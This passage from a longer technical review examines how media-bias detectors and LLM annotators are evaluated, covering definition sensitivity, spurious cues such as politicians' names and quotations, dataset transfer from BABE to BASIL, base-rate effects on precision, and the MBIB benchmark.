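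The models also gave lower ratings than people, with overall means of 2.09 to 2.45 against 3.11. GPT-4o and Claude ranked the articles similarly (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82), but the models' correlations with people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the weak correlation with people. Each article received about seven human ratings per category, and outside political bias, even a perfect judge's ratings would probably have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of those seven. The models still fell well short of that, so agreement between two models is poor evidence that either matches human judgement.

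The experiment used only one basic wording for each concept, so some of the models' shifts could have come from phrasing. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, controlled for this with three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. They compared how many labels changed under a competing definition with how many changed under a paraphrase of the same definition. For "protest", a competing definition changed 40 to 47 per cent of labels, while a paraphrase changed 6 to 12 per cent. The competing definition had the larger effect for all six concepts they tested, which did not include media bias. For hate speech, it changed no more than 5 per cent of labels, probably because the models rarely applied that label under any definition.

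Models don't follow every definition, however. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled definitions among category names, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B gave the answer that fitted the usual meaning of the names 56 per cent of the time, and the one that fitted the shuffled definitions 11 per cent. Fine-tuning on human labels made models rely more on the usual meanings and seldom made them follow the definitions more. "Linguistic bias" is vague enough to fit all three of Wessel and colleagues' definitions, which may be why their models followed each one. A new definition may have much less effect on a model fine-tuned on one dataset's labels.

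A model's stated confidence does not show whether it is using the wrong definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models definitions of toxic language borrowed from other datasets. Narrow definitions made the models flag too few posts and broad ones too many, but the models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent. One borrowed definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the dataset's own (82.6 against 82.0 per cent). Annotators may not have followed the written definition closely, in which case publishing it would not fully explain the labels.

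Models can also be more sensitive than people to the layout of a task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment under 12 layouts. Across layouts, the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points for the models and about 3 for the human annotators. The comparison is loose because the models' layouts included changes that the human ones did not, such as showing six tweets at once. Repeating the same layout gave very similar labels, so a team that used only one layout would not have noticed this sensitivity.

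### Datasets that share the word "bias"

Two datasets labeled for linguistic bias can measure different things. *Introducing MBIB* (2023) presented a benchmark of 22 datasets in nine categories of media bias, chosen from a list of 115. Wessel and colleagues report that most of those 115 used varying and often unstated definitions, so labels from two datasets in the same category aren't necessarily interchangeable. A detector may score badly on one of the datasets because it learned poorly or because it learned a different definition well.

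*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four widely used definitions of a protest. A report of young people smashing shop windows counts as a protest under some of them, but not under one that excludes violent protesters. Halterman and Keith's simulations show that if a definition is incomplete for a study's question, a more accurate model gives more precise estimates that are still wrong. They also point out that human annotators tend to ask about unclear cases, whereas a language model will usually produce a plausible label without asking.

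The experiment probably doesn't show how much real datasets differ, though. Wessel and colleagues chose the most different definitions they could defend, and gave each annotator only one kind of linguistic bias to look for. Real guidelines often combine several kinds, as BABE's do, which could make the gap between real datasets smaller than the experiment's 0.80 points. But datasets also differ in their annotators, questions and selection of texts, which could widen it.

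The researchers recommend publishing the exact definition that annotators saw. For labels made by language models, they also recommend trying at least two distinct definitions and reporting how much the results change. A second definition adds little cost with a model but could double the cost of human annotation, so a team using human annotators might test it on a small sample, preferably one with many borderline cases.

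The researchers released all the human and model ratings and the 24 definitions as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset, or MUDD. It is better suited to studying how ratings change than to training a detector, since 85 per cent of article-definition pairs have only one human rating. The researchers don't endorse using it to train classifiers that publicly label outlets or journalists as biased. That is sensible, because such a label could depend on the definition. A newspaper that avoids loaded words but often writes "a man was shot" without naming the shooter might look fair under the word-choice definition and slanted under the grammar definition.

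## What a detector reacts to: stress tests with names, groups and quotations

A detector trained on human labels can pick up accidental patterns, just as one trained on outlet labels can pick up a newspaper's style. If a politician's name appears mostly in sentences labelled biased, the model can lower its training loss by using the name to predict the label. A feature that predicts the label without making a sentence biased is called a spurious cue.

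Here is an invented collection of 1,000 sentences, 50 of which mention a Senator Hale:

| | Labelled biased | Labelled not biased | Share labelled biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Hale | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Doesn't mention Hale | 460 | 490 | 48% |

A model with no other information about these sentences might start by giving each one a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 per sentence to the loss. If it raises the probability to 0.8 for the 50 sentences about Hale, their average loss falls to 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model toward the higher probability, which it also gives to "Senator Hale arrived on Tuesday".

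A real model can also use the wording. If all 40 biased sentences about Hale contained an obvious insult and the other ten didn't, the name would barely help the model. The name helps most when the slant is too subtle for the model to recognise.

An ordinary test won't reveal the problem, because Hale's name predicts the label just as well in the held-out sentences. To find such a problem, researchers have to write sentences that contain the cue without the bias, or the bias without the cue.

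### A name on its own

In *Beyond the Surface*, Wessel and Horych (2024) stress-tested detectors trained on BABE, the collection labelled by trained students. They began by observing that one such detector classified the words "Donald Trump" alone as biased, with a confidence of 0.531, and "Hillary Clinton" alone as not biased, with a confidence of 0.809.

Neither name is slanted wording, so the detector should have classified both the same way. But 0.531 is barely above 0.5, and the detector was trained on full sentences, not bare names. The result is better evidence that the detector treats the two names differently than that it associates Trump's name with bias.

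For their main tests, Wessel and Horych used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on BABE. Three of the four tests follow CheckList, a method of testing language models one behaviour at a time. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* had suggested CheckList as a starting point for better evaluation, because F1 and accuracy give only a limited view of how a model handles something as complex as bias.

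### Which words carry the weight

The remaining test looked at individual words with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of a sentence by randomly deleting or swapping words, and runs the detector on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results:

$$\hat{p} = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here *p̂* approximates the detector's output, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if word *j* is still in the copy and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ⱼ is word *j*'s influence on the output. If removing a word lowers the output by about 0.6 regardless of which other words are missing, that word's weight is about 0.6.

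Wessel and Horych made 100 copies of each sentence labelled biased, kept the five highest weights per sentence and averaged them for each word. This gave 4,237 words with weights from −0.377 to 0.776, most of them low. The highest weights belonged to charged words such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", each of which occurs only once in the dataset. They worry that the detector relies too much on rare, striking words and too little on context, but they call this result only suggestive.

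It is weak evidence of a spurious cue, because a detector of linguistic bias ought to react to "heartlessness", the kind of word annotators were supposed to mark. Averaging also partly explains why the words are rare. A word that occurs once keeps its weight from that sentence, while the weights of a common word average out across many sentences, so rare words will tend to fill both ends of the list.

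Word weights also need care because an explanation can look sensible without being true. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, call an explanation plausible if it highlights the words a person would pick, and faithful if it highlights the words the model relies on. They trained BERT and RoBERTa detectors on BABE and scored every word by the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each word affects the processing of the others. They then calculated how often a word marked by BABE's annotators outranked an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5, and the averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, even though every detector had a macro F1 above 0.80.

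Those detectors may be relying on the wrong words, or attention may be a poor guide to what they rely on. Training the models to attend to the marked words slightly improved the larger RoBERTa's F1 and the best of its three attention scores, but it lowered the larger BERT's best attention score from 0.62 to 0.54. LIME has the advantage of rerunning the detector on changed copies of a sentence, but 100 copies are not many for sentences that average about 31 words.

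### Sentences without names

Wessel and Horych next trained a detector on part of BABE and tested it on other BABE sentences with and without their named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). Macro F1 was 0.82 with the names and 0.79 without.

If the detector depended heavily on names, the score should have fallen much further. Some of the drop may have causes other than spurious cues, because removing a name makes a sentence harder to read and can also remove part of the slant, as in "Crooked Hillary". Deleting the same number of other words from each sentence would have shown how much deletion alone lowers the score. The paper doesn't report this comparison or a margin of error.

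### Swapping one group for another

The third test used templates with a gap, such as "Followers of [religion] cannot be trusted in business" (biased) and "[Politician] held a press conference yesterday to discuss recent policies" (neutral). Wessel and Horych wrote two biased and two neutral templates for each of seven categories, with help from a language model, and filled the gaps with words from lists for three groups per category. This produced 1,900 sentences, half of them biased. Swapping the group should not change whether a sentence is biased, so a detector that ignores the group should do equally well on all three.

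| Category | F1 by group |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male 0.68, non-binary 0.69, female 0.75 |
| Origin | European 0.94, African 0.99, Asian 1.00 |
| Religion | Atheism 0.80, Christianity 0.89, Islam 0.89 |
| Disability | Sensory 0.77, physical 0.84, neurodevelopmental and mental health 0.86 |
| Politicians' names | Socialists 0.89, liberals 0.91, conservatives 0.97 |
| Political affiliation | Right-wing 0.80, centrist 0.88, left-wing 0.91 |
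| Occupation | Skilled trades 0.64, creative arts and media 0.68, services 0.70 |

The scores differ by at least 0.06 in every category, so the words in the gap matter. The scores don't show a simple partisan lean, since the detector did best on conservatives when the gap held a politician's name and worst on the right when it held a political label. It also did well on politicians' names overall. In a complete sentence, the rest of the wording seems to matter much more than the name.

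We can learn little from differences between categories, because each category has only four templates. A detector that always missed one of the two biased templates and got everything else right would have an F1 of 0.67 on biased sentences. Occupation has the same overall score, and one of its templates counted as biased praises workers as the pillars of society's well-being. The gender templates include "[Gender] are better at math and science than others". A detector trained to find slanted wording could reasonably miss this stereotype, because it contains no loaded words. Wessel and Horych accept that some templates are harder than others and base their conclusion on the differences within categories.

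F1 is an awkward measure even for those. Suppose the detector misses ten sentences from one template only when they are about men, and ten from another template only when they are about women. The F1 scores for the two groups are identical, but 20 verdicts changed with the group. Counting changed verdicts would have been better.

In the neighbouring field of fake-news detection, *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six language models the same statements with a male, female or gender-neutral speaker. Between 5.8 and 23.6 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of versions compared. Five of the models leaned consistently in one direction, and the two with the strongest lean more often judged statements false when the speaker was male. In the other models, many changes had no clear direction. Two groups can therefore have similar average scores even when individual verdicts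 change with the speaker's gender.

### Neutral sentences with biased quotations

The most worrying result concerns quotations, which are common in news. Wessel and Horych tested 50 biased and 50 neutral statements, each once on its own and once as a direct quotation attributed to someone else. They counted all the sentences with quotations as neutral, including those that quoted biased statements.

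| Sentence | Correct | Flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased statement | 82% | 41 |
| Neutral statement | 92% | 4 |
| Neutral sentence quoting a biased statement | 48% | 26 |
| Neutral sentence quoting a neutral statement | 98% | 1 |

A detector that does this would flag a reporter for accurately quoting an offensive politician. It would also make a newspaper that often quotes such people look more biased than one that ignores them.

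Wessel and Horych go a little too far in concluding that the detector fails to distinguish quoted statements from plain ones. It flagged 26 of the quoted biased statements, but would have flagged 41 if quotation made no difference. The attribution or the quotation marks therefore changed its verdict at least 15 times, though this was not often enough.

Some of the "neutral" sentences are also debatable. Many don't say who made the statement, as in "It is often said 'deaf people are not good at following instructions.'" An editor might well object that this passes on a prejudice without naming anyone who holds it. BASIL's annotators would probably have marked some of these sentences as informational bias. Quoting named speakers, as most real news reports do, would have made the test cleaner.

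The mistake also occurs outside BABE. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make this distinction in replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4, then a leading model, misclassified 8.9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 per cent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Its error rate was 15.8 per cent in cases where it had also mistaken mention for use in a separate task, and 4.5 per cent where it had not. Explaining the distinction in the instructions reduced the errors.

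Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, found something similar in a bias detector that they hadn't trained on BABE. Three copies of Llama 3.3, each with different instructions, judge a sentence and settle disagreements through a structured debate. Any copy that calls a sentence biased must cite the words responsible. On the 4,121-sentence version of BABE, the system wrongly flagged 288 sentences. Most were neutral, factual reports of partisan events, or reports of crimes and disasters that used grim words because of their subject. The system made these errors even though, in doubtful cases, a final step instructs the model to distinguish a biased author from a factual report. Joshi and colleagues don't report how many of the 288 sentences were of each kind.

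### Where the cues come from

The tests can't show that BABE's annotators are to blame for these results, because a detector could have picked up a reaction to Trump's name in at least three ways.

The annotators may have called a sentence biased more readily when it mentioned Trump. Or they may have judged every sentence fairly, but the researchers who picked the sentences by hand chose more slanted ones about Trump. Nearly all of BABE's articles date from his first presidency, so the researchers had many such sentences to choose from. Or RoBERTa may have learned to associate Trump with heated language from the text it was trained on before BABE. The first two explanations are especially hard to separate because the researchers also used the annotation guidelines, with their examples of biased and neutral text, to select sentences.

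Some of BABE's labels may mistake a biased quotation for a biased sentence, though there is only a little evidence for or against this. The *News Ninja* study by Hinterreiter and colleagues discusses a sentence in which "the quote is biased" but the sentence reporting it is not. People, like detectors, can confuse the two, so BABE's annotators may have done so. On the other hand, Joshi and colleagues counted errors against BABE's labels, so the annotators must have labelled as "not biased" the neutral political reports that the system wrongly flagged. This suggests that they often did separate the reporter from the subject. Relabelling just the BABE sentences that contain quotations would show how common the mistake is.

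For names, an experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would collect two sets of sentences about the same politicians from the same outlets, one picked by hand as for BABE and one drawn at random. Two groups of annotators, assigned at random, would label both sets. One group would see the real names, and the other would see "Politician A" and "Politician B". This would produce four sets of labels. The researchers would train several copies of the same detector on each set, using the real names in all four. They would then swap names in new sentences and count how many verdicts changed.

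If hiding the names from annotators made the detector less sensitive to them, the labels were at least partly responsible. If using the random sentences made it less sensitive, the way sentences had been selected was also at least partly responsible. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team would also train a detector on sentences without any politicians' names. If swapping names still changed its output, the association must have come from something other than names in the training sentences, most likely pretraining. Hiding the names wouldn't always work, since annotators would easily guess who Politician A was in a sentence about a border wall.

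Wessel and Horych tested only one kind of model, so their exact percentages can't be assumed to apply to other detectors. The quotation test is still worth repeating for developers, whatever causes a detector to fail it, because a detector that fails will make the same mistake on real news.

### Training on swapped sentences

If a name predicts the label only because of which sentences are in the dataset, a developer can add sentences that weaken that link. Wessel (2025) tried this in *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection* with a method called BiasAdapt. GPT-3.5 searched BABE for words tied to gender, origin, religion, political affiliation, occupation or a particular politician, then suggested replacements from an opposing group, such as a Republican for a Democrat. Each altered sentence kept the original's label, so the same wording appeared with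 several groups and the group predicted the label less well.

Wessel added up to three altered versions of each sentence, 10,986 in total, which brought the dataset to 14,659 sentences. The number of altered versions is surprising because it would require three for nearly every original sentence, yet the paper notes that some sentences contained no words to replace.

Wessel then used the templates from *Beyond the Surface* to test RoBERTa models trained with and without the additions, leaving out disability because it rarely comes up in BABE. The gap in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest group F1 scores.

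| Category | Average F1, BABE only | Average F1, with swaps | Gap, BABE only | Gap, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Wessel measured reliance on spurious cues by the variance between groups. This variance fell in four of the six categories. For origin and religion, it was unchanged after rounding, but the gaps grew slightly.

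Political affiliation is the clear success, with a smaller gap and a much better average. For gender, the gap is gone only because the detector does equally badly on all three groups, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the detector works well. A program that flagged every sentence would also have no gap, and its F1 on biased sentences would be 0.67.

Some of the swaps probably damaged the gender labels. Wessel points out that "She is caring and nurturing" fits a stereotype, while "He is caring and nurturing" goes against one, so the two sentences may not deserve the same label. Gender words were also the ones GPT-3.5 found most often (1,469 of them), so there were more chances for such errors. For occupation, it found only 35 words in the whole dataset. Swapping so few words is unlikely to have closed most of the gap, and the change may reflect chance differences between two training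 runs.

BiasAdapt also works only for cues a developer suspects. It doesn't address quotations, and the paper doesn't report whether the additions helped or hurt detection on ordinary news sentences.

### Surface cues in newer models

*BAIT* gives some reason to doubt that prompting a general language model is safer than fine-tuning a detector on a small, skewed dataset. However, its nine types concern triggers of readers' cognitive biases, which a passage can contain without slanted wording.

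Three of the types have obvious surface cues that are not enough to qualify.

| Type | Surface cue | What the annotators' codebook requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | Negative words | Harm gets more emphasis than the facts support |
| Authority bias | A cited expert or institution | The credential replaces evidence |
| Declinism | A reference to the past | The past is idealised and its problems are left out |

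Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, read ten annotated example articles and then marked passages in new ones. For these three types, 9.2 per cent of the passages the models marked matched an annotator's, compared with 26.9 per cent for the other six types. Two passages matched if the text they shared was at least half of the text they covered together. Of the passages the models marked for the three types, 60.8 per cent were in text that no annotator had marked for any type.

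These misplaced passages were more likely than random ones to contain wording associated with the bias they were marked as. Among those marked as negativity bias, 59 per cent contained a negative word, against 20 per cent of random passages of the same length. For authority bias, 59 per cent contained a term such as "expert" or "according to", against 26 per cent. For declinism, 35 per cent referred to the past, against 11 per cent. In one article, all six models marked a fact attributed to a public health agency as authority bias and a plain death toll as negativity bias. The second error resembles the false alarms that Joshi and colleagues' system raised on disaster reports.

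*BAIT* concludes that the models respond to the cue instead of the mechanism. The pattern fits that conclusion, but anyone looking for misused authority will look at passages that cite authorities and misjudge some of them. The models also had a harder task than the annotators, because they received a one-line definition of each type while the annotators had the full codebook, with its conditions and counterexamples. The researchers also left the models' reasoning modes off.

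Swapping would be a more direct test here too. The codebook includes a pair of invented passages about a nutrition expert called Helena Marsh. In the first, Marsh's reputation is the only support for a warning about a new formula. In the second, Marsh reports the results of a published study. A model that applied the definition would mark only the first passage, while one that reacted to the expert would mark both. With a few hundred such pairs, researchers could measure how often the cue alone is enough for a model to mark a passage, and whether giving the models the full codebook helps.

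## A detector moved to another dataset: from BABE to BASIL

Stress tests use sentences that researchers wrote or altered to expose one weakness. A detector can also be tested on a dataset that other people collected and labelled. This is closer to real use, because the news a reader opens won't come from the training data, but the result is harder to interpret because several things change at once. Most published scores for detectors trained on BABE come from tests on other BABE sentences, which avoids this problem.

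### Scores on BABE since 2021

The best detector in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, first published in 2021, had a macro F1 of 0.804. A year later, DA-RoBERTa reached 0.814 after training on Wikipedia edits. The next gain came from multi-task training, which trains one model on many labelling tasks together.

In *MAGPIE*, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024) collected 59 tasks with 1.2 million labelled sentences. Some tasks concerned biased wording, while others, such as recognising emotions or fake news, were only loosely related. All the tasks shared one encoder, the part of the model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and each had its own small output layer that turned those numbers into a label. Each training step used an equal number of sentences from every task and adjusted the encoder to reduce the errors on all of them. Because two tasks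 can require opposite changes to the same weight, which cancel out, the training program also corrected for such conflicts. The team then fine-tuned the encoder on BABE as usual.

MAGPIE scored 0.841 on BABE, averaged over 30 training runs, against 0.808 for a plain RoBERTa. Training first on the ten tasks most similar to BABE gave 0.823, and ten random tasks gave 0.819, so the number of tasks seems to matter more than their similarity. In 2026, *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* reported 0.85 for a RoBERTa without this earlier training.

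The teams didn't run the same test, so the apparent slow, steady progress may not be real. Some used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into fifths, training five times with a different fifth held out each time, and averaging the scores. Others tested on a single held-out set of sentences. The table shows the results different teams got with the same two kinds of model.

| Who ran the test | How | Plain RoBERTa | DA-RoBERTa |
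|---|---|---|---|
| Krieger and colleagues, 2022 | Five folds, 3,700 sentences | 0.799 | 0.814 |
| Horych and colleagues, 2024 | One held-out set, 30 training runs | 0.808 | 0.778 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | Five folds, about 4,120 sentences | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| Fahs and colleagues, 2026 | One held-out set, one training run | 0.85 | – |

DA-RoBERTa's score varies by almost six points, which is more than the rise from 0.804 to 0.85. Krieger and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia edits helped, but the order of the two models reverses in the MAGPIE comparison, where DA-RoBERTa scored three points lower than a model without that training. The benefit was already small and now looks doubtful.

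Some of the variation is chance. Fahs and colleagues tested on about 740 sentences, so a score near 0.85 has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way. The share of sentences labelled biased also differs between versions of the dataset. It is about 49 per cent in the original 3,700 sentences and seems to be about 56 per cent in the larger public download. The higher share raises F1 for teams that report it on biased sentences alone. A detector that is right 85 per cent of the time on both classes would score about 0.847 on the first version and 0.864 on the second.

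### The score of 0.926

Ghosh and colleagues' result is far above the rest, although they used an ordinary RoBERTa. Their paper calls the figure a macro F1, but it may be the F1 for the biased class alone. The detector's Hugging Face download page, *bias-detector*, lists a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.893, which give an F1 of 0.926 for that class. This mix-up would explain very little of the gap, because those numbers and the listed accuracy imply a macro F1 of about 0.92.

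Any duplicate sentences in the larger public download could also have raised the score, but they would have helped anyone who used that download. Another developer used it to train *roberta-babe-baseline*, which is described on Hugging Face as a plain RoBERTa trained at the same learning rate and tested with five folds. It averaged 0.857, and its best fold reached only 0.876.

A more likely explanation is that the detector had been trained on the test sentences. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned it "on the full BABE dataset" and then evaluated it with five folds. If they ran the finished model on each fold, every test sentence had been in its training data. Training a new model for each fold would have avoided this, and their description fits either procedure. They also loaded DA-RoBERTa from its official release instead of retraining it, and it too scored higher than originally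 reported.

None of this proves an overlap, but retraining the model from scratch for each fold would show whether there is one. Until someone does that, 0.85 or 0.86 is a safer estimate of a plain RoBERTa's score on BABE. Results are lower still in *Investigating transformer models for textual bias detection* (2026), where four models, including RoBERTa, classified 77 to 80 per cent of BABE's sentences correctly.

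### Fifteen to twenty-one points lower on BASIL

Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun asked whether training on BABE was necessary and whether it carried over to BASIL. They fine-tuned four models on BABE. To save memory, they froze a compressed copy of each model and trained only small added components. They also tested four zero-shot models, which had no training on bias labels.

The zero-shot models had learned natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. For each news sentence, the researchers had the model rate how strongly two statements followed from it, "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased", and took the higher-rated one as the model's answer.

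| Model | Macro F1 on BABE | Macro F1 on BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DeBERTa-v3, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DistilBERT, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| BART, zero-shot | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Three of the four zero-shot models did no better than chance on BABE. On BASIL, a program that flagged nothing would score about 0.44 and one that flagged everything about 0.17, so BART was probably flagging nearly every sentence. The researchers suggest that inference models learn to judge what a sentence asserts, while a loaded word usually leaves the assertion unchanged. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also tried only one wording of the two statements.

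The result also may not apply to general-purpose language models, which the study didn't test. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) report in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* that GPT-4, now an old model, reached an MCC of 0.68 on BABE's training sentences with no examples in its prompt. It did about as well as the detector they fine-tuned on BABE.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but all four fine-tuned models lost 15 to 21 points on BASIL. At least three differences between the datasets could have contributed.

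BABE consists of hand-picked sentences on contentious topics, while BASIL contains whole articles, including routine sentences about who said what and when.

The definition of bias also differs. Fahs and colleagues counted a BASIL sentence as biased if it contained either lexical or informational bias, and most of BASIL's bias is informational, such as a damaging fact in neutral wording. BABE's labels do little to train a detector to flag such sentences, so a "miss" here may mean only that the detector learned BABE's definition properly.

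Finally, biased sentences are much rarer in BASIL, where they make up about a fifth of the total, counting both kinds of bias, compared with about half in BABE. Fahs and colleagues discuss the text and the definition, and say that converting marked spans into sentence labels may have introduced errors, but they don't discuss the base rate.

A detector that correctly classifies 85 per cent of both biased and unbiased sentences has a macro F1 of 0.85 when half of the sentences are biased and 0.80 when a fifth are. The lower share of biased sentences in BASIL could therefore account for about five of the 15 points that RoBERTa lost. The same calculation gives about six points for each of the other three models, so most of the fall must have other causes.

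Two simple additions to the experiment would separate the causes further. The researchers could randomly drop unbiased BASIL sentences until half the remaining sentences were biased, which would remove the effect of the base rate. They could also test on BASIL's lexical bias alone, as they propose, which would bring the definition closer to BABE's.

The fall in scores shows that a detector that does well on BABE won't necessarily do well on a dataset that defines bias differently. It doesn't yet show how much worse these detectors are at finding loaded words in unfamiliar text. The fine-tuned models ranked in almost the same order on both datasets, so BABE scores may still help in choosing between them. But each score comes from a single training run, and the largest model, DeBERTa-v3, may have come last only because the shared training settings suited it badly.

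### What happens when biased sentences are rare

Horych, Mandl and colleagues tested on BASIL's lexical bias alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on BABE's human labels, mainly as a comparison for a detector trained on labels from language models. On BABE's test sentences, the detector trained on human labels had a precision of 0.916 and a recall of 0.772. On BASIL, precision fell to 0.169 and recall to 0.384.

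A precision of 0.169 means that five out of six flags were wrong, but much of the fall would have happened even if the detector had worked exactly as well as before. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of unbiased sentences that the detector flags) and *b* is the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose half of 1,000 BABE sentences are biased. The detector catches 386 of the 500 biased ones. At its precision of 0.916, it also flags about 35 of the 500 unbiased ones, a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. The true rate was probably nearer 9 per cent, because the reported MCC of 0.678 fits a test set in which about 56 per cent of the sentences are biased. The table uses both rates.

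| 1,000 sentences from | Biased | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news, if 10% are biased | 100 | 77 | 64 to 81 | 49% to 55% |
| BASIL, if the detector worked as it did on BABE | 60 | 46 | 67 to 85 | 35% to 41% |
| BASIL, as measured | 60 | 23 | 113 | 17% |

The 10 per cent figure comes from an earlier study by Horych, which found that about a tenth of the sentences in a sample of news articles were biased. This is one estimate, and the share will depend on the outlet and the definition of bias. If it is roughly right, about half of this detector's flags on ordinary news would be wrong, even if it distinguished biased from unbiased sentences as well as it does on BABE.

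The lower base rate explains the fall in precision from 92 per cent to between 35 and 41 per cent. The remaining fall, to 17 per cent, reflects worse performance. The detector caught only half as many biased sentences as it would have with its BABE recall, and its false-alarm rate rose to about 12 per cent. The fall in recall lowered precision more than the extra false alarms did. If recall had halved and the false-alarm rate had stayed at 9 per cent, precision would have been about 21 per cent.

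Some of the false alarms are debatable. Horych and colleagues report that the detector often flagged sentences with informational bias, which they counted as unbiased. Fahs and colleagues would have counted these flags as correct. Horych and colleagues don't report how many of the nearly 900 false alarms were on such sentences. A reader might welcome some of these flags, but a flag for biased wording would be misleading if the problem was an irrelevant fact.

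MCC, which Horych and colleagues preferred to F1, also depends on the base rate, the share of sentences that are biased. The detector's MCC fell from 0.678 on BABE to 0.174 on BASIL, but it would have fallen to about 0.5 even if the error rates had stayed the same. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, so researchers should report both. Anyone with an estimate of the base rate in their own news source could then work out what precision to expect.

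### A benchmark of 22 datasets

A test on two datasets can give misleading results if those datasets are unusual. *Introducing MBIB* presented a much broader benchmark, the Media Bias Identification Benchmark. Its researchers reviewed 115 datasets and rejected 44 because the data were unavailable or had no labels, 17 for poor quality, 15 because they covered other tasks, and 10 because they were too small. Another five didn't fit a yes-or-no format, and two weren't in English. None of the remaining 22 covered bias in which events get reported, so the researchers tested eight types of bias instead of the nine they had planned.

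They trained five language models on each type. The best F1 scores on the pooled sentences ranged from 0.89 for hate speech and 0.88 for racial bias down to 0.70 for political bias and 0.68 for fake news. Linguistic bias was in the lower half, at 0.71. No model was best on every type, and the five usually scored close to each other on the same type, so the choice of data seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

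The ranking of bias types depends on how the scores are combined. Pooling the datasets gives larger ones more influence. When the researchers scored each dataset separately and took an unweighted average, the best score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 for racial bias and rose to 0.77 for linguistic bias. Racial bias is therefore "easy to detect" only in the larger of its two datasets. MAGPIE later beat the original five models on five of the eight types, but its average of 0.77 was only slightly better.

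MBIB tests whether one kind of model can learn many types of bias, not whether a model can handle an unfamiliar dataset. For each type, the researchers mixed the datasets before splitting them into folds, so every model trained on sentences from all the datasets it was later tested on. Wikipedia edits from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus make up 84 per cent of the items for linguistic bias. The researchers also balanced biased and unbiased items, so the scores do not directly indicate how many false alarms a reader of ordinary news would see.

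The benchmark would be more useful for this question if researchers tested on each dataset in turn after training on all the others. A low score could still reflect a different definition of bias, but if detectors failed on one dataset whatever the training data, its labels would deserve a closer look.

### What a fair test for news would need

A fair test should use text like the text the detector will see. Researchers would choose outlets and months that don't appear in the training data and draw sentences at random from whole articles. They shouldn't search for slanted examples, because that is how BABE ended up with such a high share of biased sentences.

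New annotators would then label the sentences under the guidelines used for the training labels. Otherwise the test would again change both the text and the definition of bias. The annotators should also label some sentences from BABE, without being told which they are, so that the developers can check whether they apply the guidelines as BABE's students did. If the developers also want the detector to find informational bias, they should train it for that and score the two kinds of bias separately.

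To measure a recall of about 0.77 to within five percentage points, the test would need roughly 270 biased sentences. If 10 per cent of news sentences are biased, researchers would have to label about 2,700 to find that many. With five annotators per sentence, at the pay and pace of BABE's students, the labelling would cost about 5,100 euros, roughly half of what BABE cost.

Careful labelling matters even more when bias is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are biased, and the final labels include all of these plus 5 per cent of the other 900 by mistake. Then 45 of the 145 sentences labelled biased are actually fair. A perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 0.69, and its developers might raise that score by training it to repeat the annotators' mistakes. A second panel could recheck every sentence labelled biased and a random sample of the others, which would take much less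 work than labelling everything twice.

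## Labels written by language models: Anno-lexical

Horych and colleagues tested whether labels from language models could replace human ones. They had three models label 64,712 sentences for lexical bias only, using a single graphics processor. They kept 48,330 of the sentences as a dataset called Anno-lexical and trained a detector on it. At the speed and pay rate of BABE's student annotators, five people would have needed about 8,100 hours to label all 64,712 sentences, at a cost of about 121,000 euros.

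### How three models labelled the sentences

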